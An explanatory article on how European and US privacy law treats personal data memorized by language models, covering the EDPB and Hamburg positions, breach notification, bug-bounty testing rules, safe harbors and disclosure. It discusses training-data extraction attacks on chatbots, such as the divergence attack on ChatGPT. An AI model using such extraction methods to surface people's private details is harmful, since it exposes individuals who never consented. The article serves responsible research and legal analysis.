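European privacy law covers personal information even when it is public, so the owner of a phone number can have rights against the vendor even if the researcher who extracted it receives no bounty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Marta Quillfeather's email signature fits that definition, although Microsoft would probably pay nothing for it and Google's former rules excluded it as public.

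Training on the signature can still be legal. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and AI developers often rely on one called *legitimate interest*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains the conditions in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must have a lawful and genuine interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the person's own interests must not outweigh the company's. When weighing these interests, regulators can consider whether the data was public and whether the person knew it was online.

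Privacy law also covers false statements about real people. The EDPB notes that a model can produce both accurate and inaccurate personal data. If a chatbot says Quillfeather has a criminal record when she doesn't, a bounty program could close the report because the output is a hallucination, but she could still ask the company to correct the error.

### When does a model contain personal data?

The Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data still counts as personal data itself. If it doesn't, a company can store and copy the weights without applying the GDPR to them. The EDPB answered in December 2024 that regulators must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

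- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model
- someone obtains it by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

Regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else. That includes the cost, the time, the available technology, and other information an attacker might have.

The EDPB requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" but gives no figure. The test applies to each person, so a low average isn't enough. If a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of printing Quillfeather's number in any conversation, the chance that somebody has seen it after a million independent conversations is about 63%. The number of users therefore matters, and the EDPB accepts that a regulator might reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use.

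Under the EDPB's opinion, any model "designed to reply with personal data from the training when prompted" about a specific person fails the test. The opinion concentrates on models without that purpose, but general chatbots are hard to classify because people expect them to answer questions about politicians. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data*, a legal commentary, treats the prompt as the means of identifying someone. On that view, the same model might involve personal data in one application and not in another, depending on which prompts people are likely to use.

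### What extraction tests can prove

Regulators should examine how often and how thoroughly a company has tested its model, including tests for regurgitation and membership inference. The EDPB warns that passing a test against a known attack shows only that the model resists that attack. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT resisted completion tests but not the divergence attack.

A successful extraction attack is stronger evidence about whether a model is anonymous than a failed one. If a researcher shows that an ordinary user can reliably obtain a real person's phone number from the training data, the company can hardly call the likelihood of extracting that person's data insignificant. A bounty program might reject the report because the number is public, but a regulator could use the report to challenge a claim that the model is anonymous.

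The EDPB also wants the company's records to show who tested the model, when and how, and what they found. If a regulator can't confirm from them that the safeguards work, it can conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A company that releases an open-weight model can't rely on output filters to make the model anonymous, because users can run it without them.

### Why Hamburg disagreed

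Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, the German city's privacy regulator, concluded that language models don't store personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) bases this partly on how models process text. A model breaks the name Mia Müller into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely one is to follow another. The Commissioner considers these relationships to be patterns of language, unlike IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's highest court has treated as personal data because they point to a particular person or their property.

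This reasonably describes how a model learns a common surname, but it doesn't explain a memorized signature. If a model gives each digit of 555-0142 a probability close to 1 after Quillfeather's name, the relationships between those tokens contain a fact about her. The individual digits in a phone book mean nothing on their own either. The EDPB points out that information can relate to a person even when encoded in a form only a machine can read. The Munich court took a similar view of memorized song lyrics in 2025, although it was applying copyright law.

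The Hamburg Commissioner's other main argument is that extraction takes too much effort. European case law counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't require disproportionate time, cost or labor. The Commissioner says the $200 reported for the ChatGPT attack covered only the queries, not the researchers' time and expertise or their comparison of the output with nine terabytes of text.

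That criticism of the $200 figure is fair, but the researchers needed the comparison to prove that the text was memorized. Someone who wants to harass Quillfeather doesn't need it, because they can check her number by calling it. Once a prompt is public, people can use it with little skill until the vendor blocks it. The EDPB also counts personal data that users obtain by accident, without any effort.

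| Question | EDPB, December 2024 | Hamburg, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model contain personal data? | Yes, depending on the model | No |
| What do people's privacy rights cover? | Training and outputs, and also the model unless it is anonymous | Training, inputs and outputs, but not the model |
| Can a company use a model that someone else trained unlawfully? | It depends partly on whether the company checked how the developer had trained it | Yes, the developer's violation doesn't affect the company's use |

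The last row has large practical consequences because, as Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* explains, if personal data can be extracted from models, companies have to investigate a model's training before they use it, which would take considerable effort. In 2023, Denmark's regulator took a position close to Hamburg's, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only conclusions drawn from personal data.

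The EDPB's opinion now carries more weight than the discussion paper Hamburg published to encourage debate, because national regulators are supposed to take the utmost account of the EDPB's framework. The two positions lead to similar results for chatbot outputs. The Hamburg Commissioner accepts that the GDPR applies to them and tells companies to add safeguards such as filters against extraction.

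### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal just because it could be used to identify someone. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they announced in October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position then, so the existing law still applied.

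The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the member states' draft from June, also accepts that models can retain personal data. It confirms that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest where appropriate, and lists protection against regurgitation among the safeguards to consider. This is much closer to the EDPB's view than to Hamburg's. Under such a rule, a report that an attack still works could weaken the company's legal basis for using the data.

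The European privacy group noyb objects to the member states' position, which its statement *AI* (2026) describes as "creating massive loopholes for AI".

### What can the person named do?

Suppose Quillfeather lives in Hamburg and learns that an online shop's chatbot prints her phone number. She can ask the shop for access, correction or erasure even if another company developed the model. The Hamburg Commissioner says that the organization responsible for a chatbot must handle such requests, at least for its inputs and outputs. She should include the prompt, the date and a copy of the answer, because the shop may not be able to reproduce the answer. The GDPR normally gives the shop one month to respond. If the response is inadequate, she can complain to her regulator.

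In an **access request**, she asks the developer whether it holds her data and requests a copy. The developer can search its training documents for her number fairly easily, but it can't search the model's weights the same way. If it searches only her account records, it could tell her that it holds nothing while the model still prints her number.

A correction request is useful if the chatbot gives an old number or a false statement. An erasure request asks the company to delete the data, which may be in its logs, its training documents and the model.

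She can also object to the use of her data. The EDPB says companies must respect this right whenever they rely on legitimate interest. A company can still refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds that outweigh her interests.

Developers can't reliably remove one fact from a model's weights, so they usually have to block it in the output. Under OpenAI's privacy policy from early 2024, for example, people could request a correction, but OpenAI warned that it might not be able to correct every error. In that case, they could fill out a form asking OpenAI to remove their information from ChatGPT's answers.

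A filter that blocks Quillfeather's number needs some record of it, so the company has to keep part of what she asked it to delete. Blocking her name instead would also suppress harmless answers about her and anyone who shares her name.

Under the Council of the EU's draft, if specially protected information, such as health data, unintentionally ends up in a model, a developer that discovers it would have to remove it. If removal is impossible or would take clearly disproportionate effort, for instance because the developer would have to re-engineer the model, it would instead have to block the data from the model's outputs. The developer would also have to document its decision and check that the protection works.

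A developer could discover the data through an extraction report. If a researcher shows that a model prints someone's diagnosis, the developer's duty to act wouldn't depend on whether the report earned a bounty. This fallback would apply only if the developer had already taken effective steps to avoid collecting such data. It also wouldn't cover health information that users give the chatbot.

People who also want payment should keep that request separate from their access request. The draft treats an access request as abusive if the person offers to withdraw it in return for a benefit. Someone who found their own number in a chatbot's answer and offered to withdraw their access request for a bounty could therefore give the company a reason to refuse it.

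### Is an extraction report a data breach?

The GDPR defines a *personal data breach* as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorized disclosure or access. The company responsible for the data must notify its regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

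Extraction is arguably a breach, because the definition includes unauthorized disclosure, whether or not anyone broke into a server. A vendor that trains its chatbot to withhold private details has created a safeguard, and a researcher who gets past it has obtained data the vendor meant to protect. The EDPB's opinion strengthens this argument, because if the weights contain personal data, the vendor has to keep that data secure.

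The argument against calling the output a personal data breach is that the GDPR requires a breach of security, and no access control fails when a model answers an ordinary question. A company can violate the GDPR without a breach, for instance by training without a legal basis. It is also hard to call a disclosure unauthorized if the text was already on a public website. In the view of Hamburg's data protection authority, the model contains no personal data for an attacker to reach.

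Both arguments have merit, and the answer probably depends on where the text came from and which safeguard failed. The table shows the likely result in five cases, assuming the person lives in the EU.

| What the chatbot prints | Is it a breach? | Does the vendor have to notify its regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Quillfeather's signature, from a public archive | Doubtful | Probably not, because the number is easy to find anyway |
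| Her home address, since deleted from the web because of a threat | Arguable | Yes if it is a breach, because the disclosure could endanger her |
| Her private chat, memorized by a later model | Probably | Probably, depending on what the chat contains |
| Her private chat, shown to another user through a fault | Yes | Yes, unless a risk to her is unlikely |
| The details of an invented person | No | No |

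A reviewer may close a report as a content issue or as out of scope, but the vendor could still have to notify its regulator. European guidance treats a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The vendor has some time to investigate, but it can't safely leave the report in a queue for weeks. Reviewers should therefore also send any report that seems to contain real private data to the vendor's privacy team.

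The Digital Omnibus would reduce the number of notifications. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and focusing the duty on more serious breaches. The Council of the EU's June draft likewise requires notification only if a breach is likely to create a high risk. Leaking one business phone number would rarely meet that standard, but leaking a medical record could. Companies would still have to document the breaches they didn't report.

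### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, has accused OpenAI of failing to report a breach, but the case concerned a leak between users rather than extracted training data. On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The Garante imposed an emergency ban on ChatGPT and began a long investigation.

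In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports that the Garante also found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and hadn't given users the required information. The Garante ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

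The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on March 18, 2026. The annulment removed the fine and the order to run the campaign. As ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains, the court found that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, and the court didn't examine the alleged violations.

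The case therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI's training was lawful or whether the company should have reported the leak. It also offers little guidance on memorized text, because the chat titles reached other users through a fault in the service. The dispute over jurisdiction is still relevant to Quillfeather. She can complain to her local regulator, but the GDPR normally gives the lead in cross-border cases to the regulator in the country where the company has its main EU establishment.

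### The position in the United States

Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) describes Hamburg's paper as intensifying an international debate about personal data in models. California law rejects Hamburg's reasoning. Since January 2025, the California Consumer Privacy Act has specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

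However, the California law excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public. That exclusion would probably cover Quillfeather's signature in the mailing-list archive but not a private email containing the same number. California's rule on public information is therefore closer to Google's former bounty criteria than to the GDPR.

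## What may a researcher do with other people's data?

A researcher may normally collect only as much of other people's data as it takes to show that an attack works, and should then stop, report the attack and delete the data. This conflicts with the way vendors set rewards. Microsoft pays up to $4,000 for confidential records extracted from Copilot and nothing for public text. To earn a reward, a researcher therefore has to show that the extracted text is sensitive, but Microsoft also forbids researchers to look for sensitive data.

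### Testing rules

In the February 2025 version of its main bounty rules, Google tells researchers to "only ever target your own accounts" and never to attempt to access anyone else's data. It repeated both instructions in its March 2025 abuse rules, on the same page that accepted extraction of sensitive, non-public training data. A researcher who prompts Gemini from their own account follows the first instruction. The second is harder to follow, because a prompt written to extract private records is an attempt to access someone's data, even if that data is stored in a model's weights. Read literally, the second instruction would disqualify most of the extraction reports that Google invited. Google probably meant to allow only the extraction needed for proof.

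Google's FAQ supports that reading. In it, Google advises researchers who wonder how to show severity without snooping to report at once, and says the reward panel will consider the maximum impact. But elsewhere on the page, Google says it judges the impact a report demonstrates, not potential impact. A researcher who stops after one line of a private email is relying on the panel to work out what else the prompt could produce.

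Microsoft's rules conflict more directly. In the July 2026 copy of its testing rules, Microsoft prohibits access to customer or Microsoft data without explicit permission and lists "Extracting training data" as the first example. Yet it offers a Copilot bounty for such extraction. Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on November 20, 2026, a product's own bounty page takes priority over the general terms. But on the Copilot page, Microsoft tells researchers to follow the testing rules, so the conflict remains.

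Anyone who accidentally accesses data they have no right to must "stop immediately", notify Microsoft, delete the data and mention this in the report. This rule fits a divergence attack fairly well the first time, since the researcher can't choose what the model prints. But if a researcher sees a stranger's phone number and runs the prompt again, it is hard to call the next number an accident. The safest course is to get written permission before testing, or to extract only data the researcher has a right to see.

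Meta invites reports of training data extraction and, in the April 2026 version of its terms, instructs researchers to "Use test accounts when investigating issues". This rule protects account holders but barely restricts extraction, because a test account can receive the same memorized text as any other. A researcher could use one to extract a thousand phone numbers. Meta also asks researchers to contact it before doing anything its terms don't address, which includes collecting memorized personal information in bulk.

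Anthropic has stricter rules about data. Under its policy of May 7, 2026, researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it, may not keep any data they collect, and must report inadvertent access. These rules may not apply to an extraction report, because the policy covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code, and Anthropic directs reports about model responses to a separate email address. They are still a sensible standard to follow.

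### What a careful report contains

The least harmful demonstration uses the researcher's own details, a consenting colleague's, or a public text such as a software license. If a prompt makes the model print a long, unusual public passage word for word, the vendor can search its training data to see what else the prompt might reveal. But public text alone may not earn a bounty, so a researcher may need one sensitive example.

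One output containing memorized personal information is usually enough to demonstrate the problem, and it may not take long to find. Nasr and colleagues found such information in 16.9% of the outputs they tested in their attack on ChatGPT. At that rate, ten independent outputs would have an 84% chance of including at least one example, and running the prompt 200 times to measure its reliability would produce about 34. The researcher can avoid most of that exposure by measuring reliability with a harmless passage, or by using a script that counts matches and discards the text.

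Suppose that a chatbot prints Marta Quillfeather's signature from the mailing-list archive. The report could contain:

- the exact prompt, the model version, the time and the conversation ID
- a description of the output as one email signature with a name, job title, employer and phone number, all redacted
- the location of the matching message in the archive
- the number of new conversations in which the signature appeared, without copies of them
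- a note of which copies the researcher has kept and when they will delete them

Removing only her name wouldn't hide her identity, because few companies have more than one facilities coordinator. The archive location also leads to her details, so it belongs in the private report and not in a public article.

A researcher can keep a *hash*, a short code computed from a text, instead of the text itself. The same text always produces the same hash, so the researcher can delete a long output and later show that the vendor's logged version is identical. But someone can recover a short detail, such as a phone number, from its hash by guessing. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes per second can try them all in ten seconds. The same attack works if the researcher publishes a redacted signature next to the hash of the complete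 one, because readers can fill in possible numbers until the hash matches.

Checking whether text is genuine can also intrude on the person it describes. A researcher may need to search for an exact phrase to find out whether it is public, but doesn't need to call Quillfeather's number or look through her social media profiles. For a private record, the researcher should leave the check to the vendor, which has the logs and the training data. Microsoft also forbids using other people's credentials, even ones that have leaked publicly, so a researcher who extracts a password can't try it to prove that it works.

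When researchers delete other people's data, they should include copies in screenshots, downloaded logs and backups. It makes sense to ask the vendor before deleting the original conversation, because reviewers may need it to find the output. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* encourage researchers to include screenshots or video but forbid posting them publicly. For personal information, a redacted screenshot is safer than a video, which may show the full text as it appears.

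### How earlier researchers handled personal details

Nasr and colleagues blacked out identifying details in the ChatGPT signature they published. They checked possible personal information against datasets they already held, so they didn't need to contact the people named. But they searched 15,000 outputs for such information, far more than a bounty report would need, because they were measuring how often the attack exposed it. Collecting as much from a Microsoft product for a bounty would be hard to defend under Microsoft's rules.

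*Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026), which Bugcrowd published in August, is more restrictive. It describes the health information only by category, such as "diagnostic records", and leaves out the prompts. Uzonyi wants the personal details kept out permanently, even if OpenAI allows him to publish more, because the person they may describe never agreed to the discussion. Readers therefore can't judge whether the records were real. That is reasonable for a public article, but a private report may need more detail. OpenAI's first reviewer closed Uzonyi's report partly because it lacked information.

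*Training Data Vomit* also redacts its screenshots, but the researcher repeated the Gemini attack in dozens of sessions after it had, by their own account, exposed real people's data. The researcher also used Gemini to help analyze and structure the article. Anyone who does this should redact the material first, because pasting someone's details into a chatbot gives its provider another copy.

### Legal protection

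A *safe harbor* is an organization's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules. How much it protects a researcher depends on its wording. Anthropic promises not to sue if, "in our sole determination", the researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for organizations that use its platform, advises against letting one side decide this alone and against withdrawing protection retroactively. Bugcrowd distinguishes between full and partial safe harbor, and its *Disclose.io and Safe Harbor* warns that the partial version is a weaker commitment.

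Ordinary security research has had some protection from US prosecutors since 2022, when the Justice Department said it would no longer charge good-faith researchers under the main federal hacking law. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, says this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." Extraction is one uncertain case, because the researcher may only have typed an odd request into a chatbot.

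A researcher can also violate a service's terms without breaking into a system. By December 2023, ChatGPT was flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a breach of its rules. Microsoft warns that violating its testing rules or service terms can lead to a suspended account or legal action, although it has a safe harbor for good-faith testing.

HackerOne (2026) introduced a separate safe harbor for AI research on January 20. Organizations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work. This safe harbor addresses the main legal risks of extraction better than one limited to conventional hacking.

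Programs have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor by default for new programs. Adopting it doesn't change a program's scope, so a vendor could protect a researcher who extracts data and still pay nothing. It also covers only AI systems that the organization owns or controls. If an online shop's chatbot runs on another company's model, the shop can't promise that the model's developer won't object.

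A vendor also can't give up Quillfeather's rights on her behalf. She could still complain about a researcher who published her number, and in Europe, storing it may give the researcher duties under the GDPR. HackerOne suggests that authorizing research may help an organization distinguish it from a reportable data breach under some privacy laws. That seems plausible for the researcher's own access, but authorization doesn't rule out that someone else had already used the same prompt.

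Outside researchers had been asking for such protection for some time. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, summarizes a study of seven leading AI developers by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. The researchers found that none of the developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research, and that companies often block safety work through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. They proposed safe harbors for good-faith adversarial testing. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the same case to US policymakers, pointing out that Congress encourages protections for security research but had not yet done so for AI safety research.

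Account suspension matters as much as lawsuits, because a company can close an account without going to court, and a researcher who loses access can't test whether a fix works. A promise not to sue is therefore incomplete unless the company also agrees not to suspend people for good-faith tests. Vendors have a fair reason to hesitate, since automated monitoring can't easily distinguish a researcher sending thousands of extraction prompts from a thief doing the same. Registering test accounts in advance would help vendors make that distinction.

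### When the researcher may publish

Under its standard terms, Bugcrowd treats every submission, including duplicates and out-of-scope reports, as the program owner's confidential information unless the program's brief says otherwise. A researcher whose extraction report is closed as a content issue can therefore end up with no money and no right to discuss it. Bugcrowd advises researchers who want to keep the right to disclose out-of-scope flaws to report them directly to the vendor, but only reports made through its platform can earn a reward. Researchers have to choose where to report before they know how the vendor will classify the finding.

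requilence (2025), the researcher who reported answers to empty queries, chose to email OpenAI because of these terms. That left them free to warn the public, but the leak they warned about turned out to be invented text.

OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023 with a rule that findings stay confidential until its security team authorizes their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In 2026 OpenAI at first allowed Uzonyi to say only that he had "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award." It told him that it was still analyzing the issue after the fix. Bugcrowd later published his account, which suggests that OpenAI eventually let him disclose more.

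| Program | Version of the terms | When details can become public |
|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd, coordinated disclosure | August 2026 | After the fix, in a form the program owner has approved |
| Microsoft | November 2026 | A general description after the fix, and exploit details 30 days later |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| 0DIN, application flaws | October 2026 | Within 120 days if 0DIN reaches the vendor |
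| 0DIN, model flaws | October 2026 | When 0DIN decides that mainstream models are no longer materially affected |

Vendors have good reasons to delay publication. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and coordinates the timing to prevent harm to its services, customers and other parties. A working extraction prompt could expose people who don't know a model has memorized their details and can't protect themselves. Bugcrowd also has a commercial reason to accept nondisclosure. It tries to talk customers out of nondisclosure for public programs, but supports it if they insist, so that the program can start.

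Critics object that these limits on disclosure can last indefinitely. In the blog post *The Disclosure Gap*, binreaper (2026) objects that Bugcrowd sets no deadline for a program owner to answer a disclosure request and offers no way to appeal a refusal. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told TechTarget in 2023 that OpenAI's nondisclosure requirement was "shortsighted" because the public should know about risks the company chooses not to fix. Her objection is especially strong for memorized text, which can stay in a model's weights for as long as the model is in use.

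Microsoft also makes researchers ineligible for a bounty if they set a deadline for the fix. If Nasr and colleagues had sought a Microsoft bounty and set the 90-day limit they gave OpenAI, they could have lost the reward. A better compromise would let researchers wait a fixed period before describing the type of data exposed, and withhold the prompt until the vendor has blocked it.

The Gemini researcher's complaint is more about appeals than publication. According to *Training Data Vomit*, Google warned that escalating the issue outside official channels could lead to a ban on future submissions. The warning, as described, doesn't mention publishing, although the article presents the choice as staying quiet or being banned. Microsoft similarly forbids researchers from contacting its staff outside official channels to press for a different decision, but it allows one re-review if the researcher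 asks within 30 days.

Such rules protect reviewers from harassment and repeated claims. Google says in the September 2025 copy of its *Frequently asked questions* that it receives around 200 reports a week. It invites researchers who disagree with a closure to reply on the original report, and normally promises an answer. The Gemini researcher says that Google blocked further comments. If so, the warning ruled out the alternatives when Google had already closed the official route.

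Confidentiality terms can also keep a researcher from telling a person that their data was extracted. Bugcrowd's standard terms list no exception for this. If a program rejected a report about Quillfeather's private chat, the researcher could need the program's consent to warn her. Vendors could solve this by promising to notify affected people themselves, or by allowing the researcher to do so if the vendor declines to act.
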